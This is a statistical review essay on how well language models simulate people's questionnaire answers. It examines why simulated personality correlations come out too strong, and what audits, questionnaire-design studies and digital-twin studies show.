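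The language models predicted nearly as accurately as statistical models that learned from the same participants, so most of their error comes from the limited information in a short questionnaire. The paper's title calls the language models "precise" profilers, which is true of the overall pattern, but a clinician or employer who used them to assess one person would often be wrong.

### Whether similar wording explains the match

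For the wording baseline, Liu and colleagues used a reranker, a model that search engines use to score how relevant a document is to a query. Here it scored how relevant each Big Five item was to each target item. They predicted a person's answer to each target item by summing that person's twenty Big Five answers, with these scores as fixed weights. They inverted the predictions for reverse-scored items.

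Gemini's match is clearly better than this baseline can explain. Liu and colleagues do not state how well Gemini's correlations agree with the baseline's, which the formula for a partial correlation needs, but the smallest value it could take is easy to find. Whatever the missing number is, the agreement between Gemini and the human data after removing the baseline's contribution is at least

√((.92 − .52) / (1 − .52)) = .91.

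The weak point is the baseline. Like the cosines of an off-the-shelf sentence model, relevance scores are a poor guide to whether two statements agree or conflict. A scoring key only partly fixes this, because it shows which items are reverse-scored within their own scale but not that self-kindness tends to go with low neuroticism. Some of the baseline's errors may therefore be sign errors that a slightly better program would avoid.

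The choice of reranker could also matter a great deal. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, tested twelve cross-encoders, the type of model that Liu and colleagues used. A cross-encoder reads two sentences together and outputs a single score. Kainz and colleagues used these models to predict the absolute size of the correlations between Big Five traits and traits from a personality-disorder questionnaire in the answers of 502 German speakers. R² ranged from .002 to .37. Another reranker had the highest R², so using a reranker is reasonable, but two models trained for search predicted almost nothing. A bi-encoder, which embeds each sentence separately, reached .49 on English items, while the cross-encoder built on the same base model reached .009. Results from a single wording model are therefore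 weak evidence about how much wording can explain.

A fairer baseline would be closer to SurveyBot3000, whose score of .84 for whole scales in Hommel and Arslan's main test is an R² of .71. That test used different questionnaires, so the figure may not carry over. If it did, Gemini's remaining agreement would still be at least .85 by the same formula. A baseline would need an R² of about .90 to make the language model's contribution look small. A baseline that strong would show that general knowledge of which statements go together is enough, without any reasoning about the person. It would not prove that wording alone is enough, because SurveyBot3000 also learned from real survey correlations.

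### A single dimension of adjustment

Much of the match could also come from one broad judgement about whether a trait is healthy. Of the 21 target scores, 16 concern distress or how well people handle it. They include stress, anxiety, coping, self-compassion, resilience and intolerance of uncertainty. Neuroticism is largely a measure of distress, and the desirable ends of the other four traits tend to go with feeling well.

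A program could exploit this by giving each trait and each target a single rating for healthiness. Suppose it rates neuroticism −.7, conscientiousness .5, stress −.7 and optimism .6. Multiplying the ratings gives predicted correlations of .49 between neuroticism and stress, −.42 between neuroticism and optimism, −.35 between conscientiousness and stress, and .30 between conscientiousness and optimism. All four are plausible, although the program has no information about how stress differs from a lack of optimism. The reranker scores relevance, so it would be bad at rating healthiness, and its failure isn't evidence against this explanation.

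Researchers could test for this by having a model or a few people rate how healthy each item sounds, then using the ratings as a second baseline. They could also remove the first principal component from the human and simulated scores and compare the remaining correlations. Emotional suppression is a useful target because a reserved person may keep feelings private without being unhappy. If the models still matched the human pattern on targets like this one, they would have to be distinguishing traits by more than whether they are good or bad.

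*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence from seven more varied questionnaires, including measures of empathy, loneliness and whether people see themselves as independent of others. The researchers gave each model a person's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to predict the rest, using each of the seven as the input in turn. The strongest of the 14 model variants, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, produced correlations that agreed with the human ones at .81 (an R² of about .65), which is good but well below .92. The broader questionnaires may be harder to predict from a single dimension, or the lower score may reflect smaller and older models.

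### What the models wrote before answering

The second half of the study by Liu and colleagues examines reasoning traces, the text that models write in reasoning mode. Other language models read each trace and marked which of the twenty Big Five answers the prediction had relied on. The result is an attribution profile, a set of twenty weights that add up to 1. Profiles from different reasoning models correlated .93 on average.

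The researchers compared these profiles with the weights in a Bayesian ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. They had fitted it to the participants' real answers, and it predicted better than the language models did. For single items, the average correlation between the profiles and the regression weights was only .207 (an earlier version of the paper gave .621). When the researchers added up the weights of the four items for each trait, the correlation rose to .981. They conclude that the models work from concepts, identifying the right trait first and making little distinction between the items that indicate it.

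The correlation of .981 compares only five numbers, and one large number can make it that high. For example, the regression might give neuroticism 60% of the weight, extraversion and conscientiousness 12% each, and agreeableness and openness 8% each. A model that also gave neuroticism 60% but swapped the 12s and the 8s would have the other four traits in the wrong order, and the correlation would still be .984. The real profiles were probably closer than that, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was .017 in Liu and colleagues' data and would be .032 in this example. Even so, a model could do well on this test mainly by giving neuroticism the most weight for questionnaires about distress.

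The poor match for single items also has other possible explanations. Items from the same scale overlap, so a regression can often move weight from one neuroticism item to another with little loss of accuracy, which makes its item weights partly arbitrary. The way people and models write may also contribute. If a trace mentions "high neuroticism", a reader who has to assign that phrase to items will naturally spread it over all four, whichever items the model used.

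Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether a reasoning trace describes the process that produced the answer, because a model could write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way. Their own results also give reason for caution, because models in standard mode reproduced the human correlations well without writing a trace. Those models may have gone through the same steps in their activations, but writing the steps out can't have been necessary to match the human pattern.

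### Replacing the answers with a summary

Traces often include a short description of the person, for example as pessimistic and prone to worry. Liu and colleagues had each model extract these summaries from its own traces, then reran the predictions with the summary alone and with the summary plus the twenty answers. The table gives the average individual-level correlation in each condition.

| Model | Summary only | Answers only | Both |
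|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | .403 | .442 | .445 |
| Qwen | .399 | .432 | .435 |
| GLM | .395 | .418 | .421 |
| DeepSeek | .361 | .376 | .402 |
| Gemini | .345 | .374 | .389 |

The summary alone, a few sentences long, preserved 91 to 96% of the correlation that the model achieved from the twenty answers, and the slopes fell only slightly. This fits the idea that models compress the answers into a description of a person.

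But the summaries come from traces that a model wrote while predicting a particular questionnaire, so they may contain the model's conclusions about that questionnaire. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, a passage on risk perception describes someone "often overestimating the probability of negative events". A model given that summary already has most of the answer to the risk questionnaire. A cleaner experiment would have a model summarise the twenty answers before it knew which questionnaire came next.

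Liu and colleagues also emphasise the last column, which shows that adding the summary to the answers improved all five models. They infer that the summary contains "emergent, second-order information" about how traits interact. The improvement was only .003 for Claude, Qwen and GLM, but .015 for Gemini and .026 for DeepSeek. A model wrote the summary from the same twenty answers, so it cannot contain new facts about the person, though it can make the existing information easier to use. It might help by describing how traits interact, but it could also help in more ordinary ways, such as by correcting an occasional misreading of the answers.

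Researchers could test whether a model uses the summary it writes by changing the summary halfway through a trace. If they replaced "prone to worry" with "rarely worries" and left the twenty answers alone, a model that relied on its summary should predict lower anxiety. Liu and colleagues describe their analyses as mainly observational and call for interventions in future work.

### Knowledge and reasoning

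The twenty answers show how anxious a person is, but not how anxiety relates to resilience or self-compassion, so the model must have learned those relations in training. It may have learned them from novels, online forums, or the many psychology papers that report correlations between the Big Five and well-known questionnaires such as the Perceived Stress Scale. Liu and colleagues therefore cannot be entirely right that such sparse input forces a model to reason from the prompt instead of retrieving what it learned in training.

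The predictions do not seem to depend on recognising a questionnaire by name. Hsu and colleagues removed the questionnaires' names in a test with 50 participants and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agreement with the human correlations was .75 without the names and .73 with them. The items were still there, however, and a model might recognise those.

The conclusion of Liu and colleagues holds in the limited sense that applying general knowledge to a particular person is a kind of reasoning. The model has to interpret twenty answers, select the relevant ones and turn them into a rating. But a linear regression also predicts ratings from these answers, and it did so better than the model. Its weights are the same for everyone, so it cannot account for interactions between traits, such as worry having a different effect in a disciplined person than in a disorganised one. The strong pattern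 match is therefore not evidence that the models account for such interactions.

Evidence of that would have to come from cases where a weighted sum fails. Researchers could look in human data for combinations of traits whose effect on stress differs from the sum of their separate effects, then check whether a language model predicts the difference. A model that predicted stress better than the regression for people with those combinations would show an ability that neither the R² of .92 nor the summaries can establish.

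### The limits of one sample

The participants were also an unusual group. Lu and colleagues report age and sex only for the 418 people whose answers they kept from a follow-up two-week diary. They were 18 to 50 years old, with an average age of 24, and 80.5% were women. The participants answered during China's first wave of COVID-19, when stress and uncertainty may have been related to personality differently than in ordinary times.

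Hsu and colleagues found a similar match in 272 Taiwanese university students, so the result doesn't depend on one dataset. They also split their sample into random halves 2,000 times and measured how closely the correlations in the two halves matched. The two models they compared with this benchmark, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, matched the human data less closely than the halves typically matched each other. A benchmark like this makes an R² easier to judge, because even a second group of people would not reproduce the first group's correlations exactly.

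The Taiwanese participants were again young and Chinese-speaking, so a model that applied one textbook pattern to everybody could do well in both studies. To find out whether models represent a particular population, researchers need human answers from groups whose correlations differ, such as retired people and students, or people from countries where modesty affects self-ratings differently. Hsu and colleagues point out that translating the prompts into another language is no substitute for those answers.

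## Why the simulated correlations are too strong

Gemini's simulated correlations followed the human pattern closely but were about 40% too strong. All twelve configurations that Liu and colleagues tested had an amplification slope *k* above 1. The problem also occurs outside personality. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study of simulated philosophers whose views on different questions were too closely correlated.

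The cause matters to anyone who wants to use simulated data. If a model removes the random error from people's answers, its correlations could be closer to the true ones than those in the human data. But if the excess is a by-product of making predictions, the simulated correlations are too strong.

### The idealised respondent

Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that models remove random error from the answers. They describe a model as an idealised participant that never misreads an item or loses concentration. Spearman showed that random error weakens correlations, so the relations between traits should appear at full strength in answers without it. Liu and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence for this explanation.

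One possible explanation is that the models' answers were more reliable, with a mean alpha of .87 against .75 for people. Alpha was higher for the models on 16 of 18 scales, and the models' alphas resembled one another much more than they resembled the human ones. But alpha is calculated from the correlations between items, not from the error itself, so a high alpha partly restates the finding that the simulated correlations are strong. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that a simulated population can reach a high alpha if its members are stereotypes whose answers "move in lockstep".

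Liu and colleagues also applied Spearman's correction to the human correlations but not the simulated ones, and the slopes of all the models fell to around 1. This is weaker support than it looks, because the correction goes too far for correlations between a Big Five trait and a target score. It removes the error in both scales, but the human and simulated comparisons use the same Big Five scores, and the model received those twenty answers with their errors included. An idealised participant could remove only the error in the target score. With a reliability of .75, that would strengthen the correlations by a factor of 1/√.75 = 1.15, well short of Gemini's 1.42.

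For the third test, Liu and colleagues kept only the 309 participants who had not rushed through any questionnaire. Correlations in this attentive group were slightly stronger than in the full sample, with a slope of 1.08. That is in the right direction, but only about a fifth of the way from 1 to 1.42. The plotted comparison also seems to include only correlations among the Big Five traits.

In the last test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the predictions of a linear regression, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. They call this a "near-causal link" between noise and amplification. The test does show that noise weakens correlations, but Spearman's formula already implies that. The initial slope of 1.55 is more interesting, because the regression was fitted to the participants' own error-filled answers and had no representation of an ideal respondent, yet its correlations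 were more exaggerated than Gemini's.

### How ordinary regression exaggerates correlations

A regression exaggerates correlations because its predictions leave out everything the traits cannot predict. Liu and colleagues do not give the following derivation or the calculations after it, although the calculations use figures from their paper.

Express every score in standard deviations from its average. A person's actual stress score *y* is then the best linear prediction from the five traits, *ŷ*, plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with every trait, since otherwise the prediction could be improved. A trait therefore has the same covariance (the average product of two such scores) with predicted stress as with actual stress. But predicted stress varies less. Its standard deviation is *R*, the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual stress.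 Dividing the covariance by this smaller standard deviation gives

correlation of trait with *ŷ* = (correlation of trait with *y*) / *R*.

Statisticians call this correlation a structure coefficient, and *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* gives the same formula. Under this formula, both correlations doubled in the earlier example with two traits because *R* was .50. This *R* describes how well traits predict one score across people, and is a different quantity from the R² of .92 for Gemini's match with the human pattern.

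A language model is a noisier predictor than the best regression. Suppose that it weighs the traits correctly but adds noise with variance *s*² that is unrelated to the person. The standard deviation of its predictions rises from *R* to √(*R*² + *s*²), and the covariances stay the same. The slope and the individual-level accuracy *r* are then

*k* = 1 / √(*R*² + *s*²) and *r* = *R*² / √(*R*² + *s*²) = *R*²*k*.

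The table works this out for traits that explain 27% of the variation in a target, so that *R*² is .27.

| Noise variance *s*² | Slope *k* | Accuracy *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | .52 |
| .11 | 1.62 | .44 |
| .23 | 1.41 | .38 |
| .73 | 1.00 | .27 |

The second row almost exactly matches Claude's result (1.62 and .442), and the third is close to Gemini's (1.41 and .374). In the last row, the simulated scores vary as much as human scores and correlate as strongly, but the accuracy is only half of what it could be. A simulation of this kind can't produce both the best guess about each person and realistic correlations across people.

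If models differ mainly in how much noise they add, *r*/*k* should be about the same every time, namely *R*². Liu and colleagues report *r* and *k* for five models in three conditions. Each cell below gives the slope, followed by *r*/*k* in brackets.

| Model | Summary only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.54 (.262) | 1.62 (.273) | 1.65 (.270) |
| Qwen | 1.51 (.264) | 1.56 (.277) | 1.61 (.270) |
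| GLM | 1.44 (.274) | 1.52 (.275) | 1.54 (.273) |
| DeepSeek | 1.36 (.265) | 1.38 (.272) | 1.44 (.279) |
| Gemini | 1.33 (.259) | 1.41 (.265) | 1.44 (.270) |

All fifteen ratios lie between .26 and .28, although the accuracies range from .345 to .445. Liu and colleagues stress that models with steeper slopes also predicted individuals better, with an R² of .95 across models, and they inferred that amplification is "a core functional mechanism". The nearly constant ratio allows a simpler explanation. A less noisy prediction has both a steeper slope and a higher accuracy, so neither has to cause the other.

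The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the models weigh the traits roughly as the best regression would, that their noise is unrelated to both the traits and the real scores, and that all the target scores are equally predictable. The last is surely false. If half of the targets had an *R* of .70 and half an *R* of .22, the average *R*² would still be .27, but the slope without noise would be 1.71 instead of 1.92. Such differences may partly explain why the regression's slope was only 1.55, and that figure may also include some of the added noise. The ratio *r*/*k* is less sensitive to such differences. It equals the average *R*² across the targets, however much they differ, as long as the five traits are uncorrelated with one another.

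The wording baseline is consistent with this explanation. It was also a weighted sum of the twenty answers, and it exaggerated the correlations nearly as much as Gemini did, though many of its exaggerated correlations were in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues describe its slope of .99 as a failure to amplify. But the slope equals the correlation between the simulated and human values times the ratio of their standard deviations, so a poor fit lowers the slope even when the simulated values are too spread out. For the baseline, the correlation was √.52 = .72, so its simulated correlations must have been .99/.72 = 1.37 times as spread out as the human ones. The same calculation gives 1.48 for Gemini.

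### The correlations among the target scores

The regression account less easily explains the correlations among the target scores themselves, where Gemini's slope was 1.41. Predicted stress and predicted anxiety, for example, have independent noise, so they correlate only through the traits both were predicted from. If *C* is the part of the human correlation that the five traits account for, the simulated correlation should be *k*² times *C*. Since *k* is 1.42, *k*² is about 2, so a slope of 1.41 fits this account only if the Big Five answers explain about 70% of the human correlations between targets.

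That's possible because so many of the targets concern distress, but it's high. If the true share is lower, the models' errors must be correlated across questionnaires. A model might infer that someone is fragile and raise its estimates of that person's stress, anxiety and intolerance of uncertainty together by more than the twenty answers justify.

Liu and colleagues' explanation fits better here. Both scores in each pair are simulated, so removing the error from both would strengthen the correlations by a factor of 1/.75 = 1.33, not far from 1.41. But their explanation predicts a clearly lower slope for traits with targets (1.15) than for targets with one another (1.33), and the two slopes they found were practically equal. Neither account explains both slopes without further assumptions.

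A stronger objection to the idealised participant explanation is that the models predicted people's stress scores too inaccurately. A model that gave each person's stress score without measurement error would correlate √.75 = .87 with the score the person actually got, but the models' correlations averaged between .37 and .44. The models may still answer like some ideal population, but they did not remove the error from these 816 people's answers.

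Liu and colleagues have published their data, so others could test the two accounts on each questionnaire. If the models remove measurement error, they should exaggerate correlations most on the least reliable scales. If they instead work like a regression on the Big Five, they should exaggerate most on the scales the Big Five predict worst, even very reliable ones. Researchers could also have people fill in the nine questionnaires on several days and average their answers. If measurement error is the cause, the human correlations should then rise nearly to the simulated ones. If the regression account is right, they should stay well below them.

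Research on attitudes provides some evidence for the regression account. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares simulated answers with real ones and with the conditional mean, the average answer expected from people with the same profile. The conditional mean correlated .436 with real answers, .586 with Gemini's and .549 with GPT-5-mini's. The simulated answers correlated only .279 (Gemini) and .259 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the matching person. If simulated and real answers were related only through the conditional mean, these correlations would be about .586 × .436 = .26 and .549 × .436 = .24. The observed values are only slightly higher, so the models seem to have predicted little beyond the typical answer for people with the same profile.

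This undermines Liu and colleagues' claim that models are "actively refining noisy inputs into theory-consistent representations". The match in pattern is unaffected because it does not depend on how steep the slope is.

### An audit in Lithuania

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) describes a broader test of simulated respondents. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change and engagement with change. The researchers asked 37 models to answer as 100 of these employees.

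The models received much less relevant information than in Liu and colleagues' study. A profile card listed eleven facts, such as the person's gender, age, education, job level, time in the job, sector and size of employer. It also included two ratings, of how large and how relevant recent changes at work were. It contained no personality scores and none of the 68 answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five comparisons into one similarity score between 0 and 1. The comparisons cover how often each answer occurs, how the items correlate, the reliability of one scale, a mediation effect and the differences between demographic groups. They also scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that has no access to the meaning of the items. It learns how often people choose each answer and how the answers correlate, then generates random respondents with the same properties.

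| Source of the answers for the 100 people | Similarity to the 263 employees |
|---|---|
| The same people's real answers | .89 |
| Gaussian copula that learned from the other 163 employees | .82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | .81 |

Matching the copula is impressive for the language models, because the copula learned from real answers to the same questionnaire and they did not. But a researcher who already has such answers gains little from using a language model. A simple classifier also could not tell the copula's simulated respondents from real people, whereas for the typical language model it rated the simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated in 99% of human–simulated pairs.

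The same researchers later showed that the ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. The copula learned from 163 of the 263 people it was scored against. When they used only the other 100 as the reference, twenty copula samples averaged .75, a second group of 100 real people averaged .79, and the best language model reached .84. At this sample size, the total score can't separate the best models from real respondents. The models still fell clearly short on the distribution of answers, where the best scored .90 and the second human group .99.

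The models avoided the ends of the rating scale. A simulated person's answers had a standard deviation of .79 points across items, compared with 1.19 for a real person's. In the typical model, the spread of answers to a given item was also about half the human spread.

The models also exaggerated relations between the questionnaires. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the relation between two variables runs through a third. Among the employees, positive attitudes to change went with better self-rated performance partly because they went with higher engagement, and the size of this indirect effect was .16. All but one of the models reproduced its direction, but the typical size was .42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven other chains of three variables for which the human data showed no significant indirect effect. When they pooled the models' answers, four of the seven effects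 were significant. Pooling creates a very large sample in which even tiny effects are significant, so the results for single models are more informative. With 100 simulated people, the typical model produced a significant effect in two of the seven chains and one model did so in six, while the copula did so in none.

### Inventing differences between people

In October, the same team published a sequel, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which covered 47 text-generating models. They corrected how they had scored reverse-worded items, and their main conclusion held. They also measured the strength of the correlations directly. The average correlation between items was .36 in the median model and .22 among the 263 employees. In 42 of the 47 models, it was higher than among the 100 people being simulated. The first principal component, which reflects something like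 a generally positive or negative attitude to work, accounted for 49% of the variation in the median model and 28% among the employees.

Regression on the profile card cannot produce this result by itself, because the card contains too little information. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the profiles and answers of the other 163 employees. It forecast a person's answers only 1.0% better than the overall frequency of each answer did. Its rounded predictions matched the human pattern of item correlations at .23, compared with .73 for the median language model.

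The human correlations must therefore come mostly from differences that the card does not record, such as whether someone likes their job. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model can reproduce these correlations only by inventing such differences, and that most models overdo it. Given a card for a 45-year-old manager in finance, a model might invent a committed, optimistic character and answer all 68 items accordingly. A real employee who fits the card may be committed but dread the next reorganisation. The regression account of Liu and colleagues' data seems to require related errors across questionnaires, and the same habit would produce them.

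The sequel also tested fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing one, so the researchers could add noise in a controlled way. When they used the average answer implied by the probabilities, one dimension accounted for 52 to 85% of the variation, as we would expect from predictions that contain little except a general impression of the person. When they drew each answer at random according to the probabilities, the spread of answers was close to that of human answers, but agreement with the human pattern of correlations fell for all fourteen models, and by more than half for seven.

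Making a model's output more random does not fix this either. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports that, across 139 pairs of measures, raising the temperature above the default moved the simulated correlations further from the human ones in all three models. Random noise shifts each answer independently, whereas a real person's departures from the average for similar people are related to one another. Someone who is unusually enthusiastic about one aspect of the job, for example, tends to be enthusiastic about others.

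### Whether low variance is to blame

In the August audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the strong item correlations to the narrow range of answers, because "there is less variance to disagree on". This explanation holds only under a condition they do not state, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the differences between people. If everyone's answers moved halfway towards the average, each correlation would stay the same.

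How a loss of variance changes the correlations depends on which part of the variance disappears. Suppose each answer consists of a part shared by all the items, with variance *g*, and a part specific to that item, with variance *u*. The correlation between two items is then *g*/(*g* + *u*). The table starts from the human average of .22 and halves different parts of the variance.

| Change | Shared variance *g* | Item-specific variance *u* | Correlation |
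|---|---|---|---|
| None | .22 | .78 | .22 |
| Both parts halved | .11 | .39 | .22 |
| Only the shared part halved | .11 | .78 | .12 |
| Only the item-specific part halved | .22 | .39 | .36 |

Low variance inflates the correlation only in the last row, where the item-specific part disappears. If the shared part shrinks instead, the correlation falls, which is why traits often correlate weakly in groups of very similar people.

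The figures in the sequel suggest that both parts shrink, but the item-specific part shrinks more. In the median model, the standard deviation of an item was .54 of the human value, so its variance was .54² = .29 of the human variance. With an average correlation of .36, the shared part comes to .36 × .29 = .10 and the item-specific part to .19. By this rough estimate, the models lose about half of the shared variance and three quarters of the item-specific variance. Simulated employees too rarely give combinations of answers that a real employee may give, such as feeling energetic at work but hating to get up in the morning.

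A model's answers can vary too little without its correlations being too strong. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4-mini's item answers was only .28 of the human value, far below that of the typical model, but its average item correlation was .23, almost exactly the human figure. If a narrow range were enough to inflate correlations, this model should have had some of the strongest.

### Simulated answers in questionnaire design

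Simulated respondents look more useful when researchers only need to know which items belong together. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of whether simulated respondents could replace people in the early testing of a questionnaire. In each study, GPT-4o-mini impersonated about 300 British adults described only by age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. The researchers averaged its answers over three wordings of the prompt.

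Two of the studies simulated answers to existing questionnaires and tested whether the items grouped as intended. The main measure was the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1 and is usually considered acceptable from .90. A questionnaire on noticing climate change in daily life failed with an index of .83, and one on confidence with digital technology passed with .945.

The other two studies were harder tests because their questionnaires were new. The team drafted items about shame and guilt over using AI and about anxiety over AI, had experts screen them, and used simulated answers to decide which items to keep and how to group them. They then gave each questionnaire to about 300 people. The groupings fitted the human answers well, with fit indices of .96 and .94. GPT-4o-mini cannot have memorised these answers, because its training data ended more than a year before the team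 collected them.

Both new questionnaires also passed the tests of configural, metric and scalar invariance between simulated and real people. Scalar invariance, the strictest of the three, requires that simulated and real people with the same trait level give the same average answer to each item. The final test requires equal item-specific variance in both groups, and all four questionnaires failed it, most of them badly. The simulated scores also had the wrong variances and distribution shapes.

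These results are compatible with the Lithuanian ones, because a model that groups items needs to get the relative strength of the correlations right, and exaggerating them does little harm. The task is also fairly easy when experts have chosen items that are clearly about shame, guilt or feeling like an impostor, since SurveyBot3000 could predict much of the correlation between scales without data on any respondent.

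Only in the study of digital confidence could the team match each simulated person to a real one, and the resemblance was weak. Simulated and real scores on the same ability correlated between .20 and .34. The simulated abilities were also hardly distinct from one another, and every simulated score correlated most strongly with the real scores for solving problems, whichever ability it was meant to measure. GPT-4o-mini had apparently guessed a general level of confidence from age and gender and applied it to every ability.

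Cipriani and colleagues recommend simulated data for early drafts of a questionnaire but advise against using it to validate individual scores. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė similarly consider language models good enough for a first guess at the direction of an effect, but they warn against using them to decide how many people a study needs, which is where the exaggeration is most harmful. If the true correlation between two traits is .20, a study needs about 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With Gemini's slope of 1.42, the simulated correlation would be .28, and about 95 people would seem to be enough. A study of that size would miss the real correlation about half the time.

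## How recovery changes with the amount and kind of personal information

Liu and colleagues gave models twenty answers about each person, and the Lithuanian audit used a card with eleven facts. It's hard to tell from these two studies which information matters, because the people, questionnaires and models all differed. Zhang and Ma kept these constant and varied only the information about each person in the prompt.

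### From a few facts to a full record

Zhang and Ma take their main data from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes it as a four-wave survey of 2,058 Americans, with 14 demographic questions, 19 personality tests, and measures of cognitive ability, economic preferences and decision-making. Zhang and Ma had four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Plus) answer the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory in the role of each person.

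The researchers gave the model the rest of the record in seven combinations. The sparsest contained only demographic facts, such as age, income, religion and party, or only the person's answers to 17 decision tasks. The richest contained everything. For the others, the researchers sorted the psychological scales by how strongly they correlated with the Big Five among the real participants, and supplied only those with correlations above .5, below .5 or below .3, along with the demographics and decision tasks.

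The table shows the range across the four models. The item and trait columns show correlations between real and simulated scores across people, averaged over items or the five traits. The profile column shows the correlation across items within one person. The last column compares how real and simulated Big Five scores correlate with 21 other scores.

| Information in the prompt | Item | Trait | Profile | Match with human trait network |
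|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks only | .05–.07 | .07–.09 | .42–.50 | .23–.30 |
| Demographics only | .08–.13 | .13–.22 | .44–.50 | .55–.72 |
| Both, plus scales below .3 | .14–.21 | .22–.33 | .48–.53 | .59–.77 |
| Both, plus scales below .5 | .25–.34 | .38–.52 | .51–.57 | .79–.90 |
| Both, plus scales above .5 | .39–.47 | .60–.68 | .55–.62 | .97–.98 |
| Full record | .37–.48 | .58–.69 | .56–.63 | .96–.98 |

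The relevant scales did as well as the full record, and slightly better for gpt-oss-120b. The decision tasks barely helped, and adding them to the demographics left the item correlations at .07 to .12.

Profile correlations hardly depend on information about the person. When the models had only the decision tasks, their profile correlations for the conscientiousness items were .82 to .86, although the item correlations for the same trait were about .07. The profile correlations were high because most people say that they do a thorough job and aren't lazy.

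Accuracy also changes little with more information. In this research, it usually means one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. It rose only from .73–.76 with demographics to .77–.81 with the full record, which on a five-point scale cuts the average error from about 1 point to .8 or .9. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of .748 for twins built from the full Twin-2K-500 record, but random answers scored .629. Across the varied outcomes in that study, full records were not significantly more accurate than demographics alone, although they improved the correlations. A long record apparently helps much more when the target is personality and the record contains other personality tests.

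### What the models add to a single scale

Some of those tests are very close to the target. For example, one of the scales above .5 is another conscientiousness questionnaire. The next table compares the twins' trait scores with the scale in the record that correlates most strongly with each trait. The figures are from Zhang and Ma, who do not make this comparison themselves.

| Trait | Best single scale | Correlation with trait | Twins with full record |
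|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness (another test) | .72 | .72–.79 |
| Neuroticism | Depression | .62 | .67–.74 |
| Openness | Need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) | .62 | .55–.69 |
| Agreeableness | Horizontal collectivism (closeness to equals) | .54 | .63–.72 |
| Extraversion | Horizontal collectivism | .34 | .31–.55 |

For conscientiousness, a researcher could use the other questionnaire instead of a language model with little loss. For agreeableness, the models clearly gained something by combining scales, and most of them also did for extraversion, which no single scale predicts well. A regression on all the scales would be a stricter benchmark, since it can combine them too.

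In the same data, when the prompt contained the weakly related scales, self-monitoring (probably one of them) correlated .31 to .55 with the twins' extraversion, compared with .26 in people. Depression, which was not in that prompt, correlated only .22 to .38 with the twins' neuroticism, compared with .62 in people. The simulated scores depend too much on what is in the prompt and too little on everything else, as the regression account of inflated correlations predicts.

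The models also produced correlations that the human data don't support. In the same condition, a preference for owning few things correlated with lower extraversion in Gemma's and gpt-oss's simulations (−.39 and −.32), but the human correlation is .03. Zhang and Ma call this problem unintended confounding. A prompt that gives someone's age as 65 may also lead a model to answer as if the person were retired, in poor health or on a certain income, even though the researcher specified none of these.

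### Personality as a network of items

A model could match all the correlations between traits and other scales and still get the relations among the 44 items wrong. Zhang and Ma checked these relations with a psychometric network, in which each node is an item and each edge is a partial correlation between two items.

Suppose "worries a lot" correlates .60 with "can be tense" and .30 with "can be moody", and "can be tense" correlates .50 with "can be moody". The partial correlation between worry and moodiness, controlling for tension, has the numerator .30 − .60 × .50 = 0. Tension therefore accounts for their whole correlation, and the network has no edge between them. The real calculation controls for all the other items at once, and a method called the graphical lasso sets the smallest edges to zero.

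Each trait is a community in the network rather than a factor. A community is a group of items with many strong edges between them. The researchers found the communities with an algorithm that takes short random walks from item to item. A walk tends to stay inside a dense group, so items that the same walks reach probably belong together.

The network method tests configural invariance by checking whether items form the same communities for people and twins. The researchers re-estimated the network on many resampled sets of respondents and dropped any item that fell in its usual community in less than 70% of them. They called the result partial if they had to drop items to get the expected Big Five groups, or if one trait split into several communities.

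The researchers tested metric invariance by comparing network loadings between humans and their twins. An item's loading is the sum of the absolute weights of its edges within its own community. If an item's edges were .30, .20 and .10 for humans and .40, .25 and .15 for twins, its loadings would be .60 and .80. To see whether a difference like this .20 could be chance, the researchers shuffled the labels "human" and "twin" many times and recalculated the difference each time. An item fails if its real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

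They chose this approach over conventional invariance tests because the twins' answers vary so little that the twins would almost certainly fail the strictest of those tests, even if the items were related in the right way.

### The same five communities but different loadings

Of the 28 combinations of model and input, 15 reproduced the five communities in full, 12 did so partially and one failed. Gemma succeeded with all seven inputs, including the decision tasks, which revealed almost nothing about the person's traits. Reproducing the five communities is therefore evidence that a model has learned which statements go together, and it requires no insight into individuals. More information didn't always help. When gpt-oss had the most relevant scales, the three openness items about art split from those about ideas and imagination.

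No comparison between humans and twins reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. With the full record, DeepSeek's loading for "is full of energy" was .19 higher than the human loading, while its loading for "is relaxed, handles stress well" was .26 lower.

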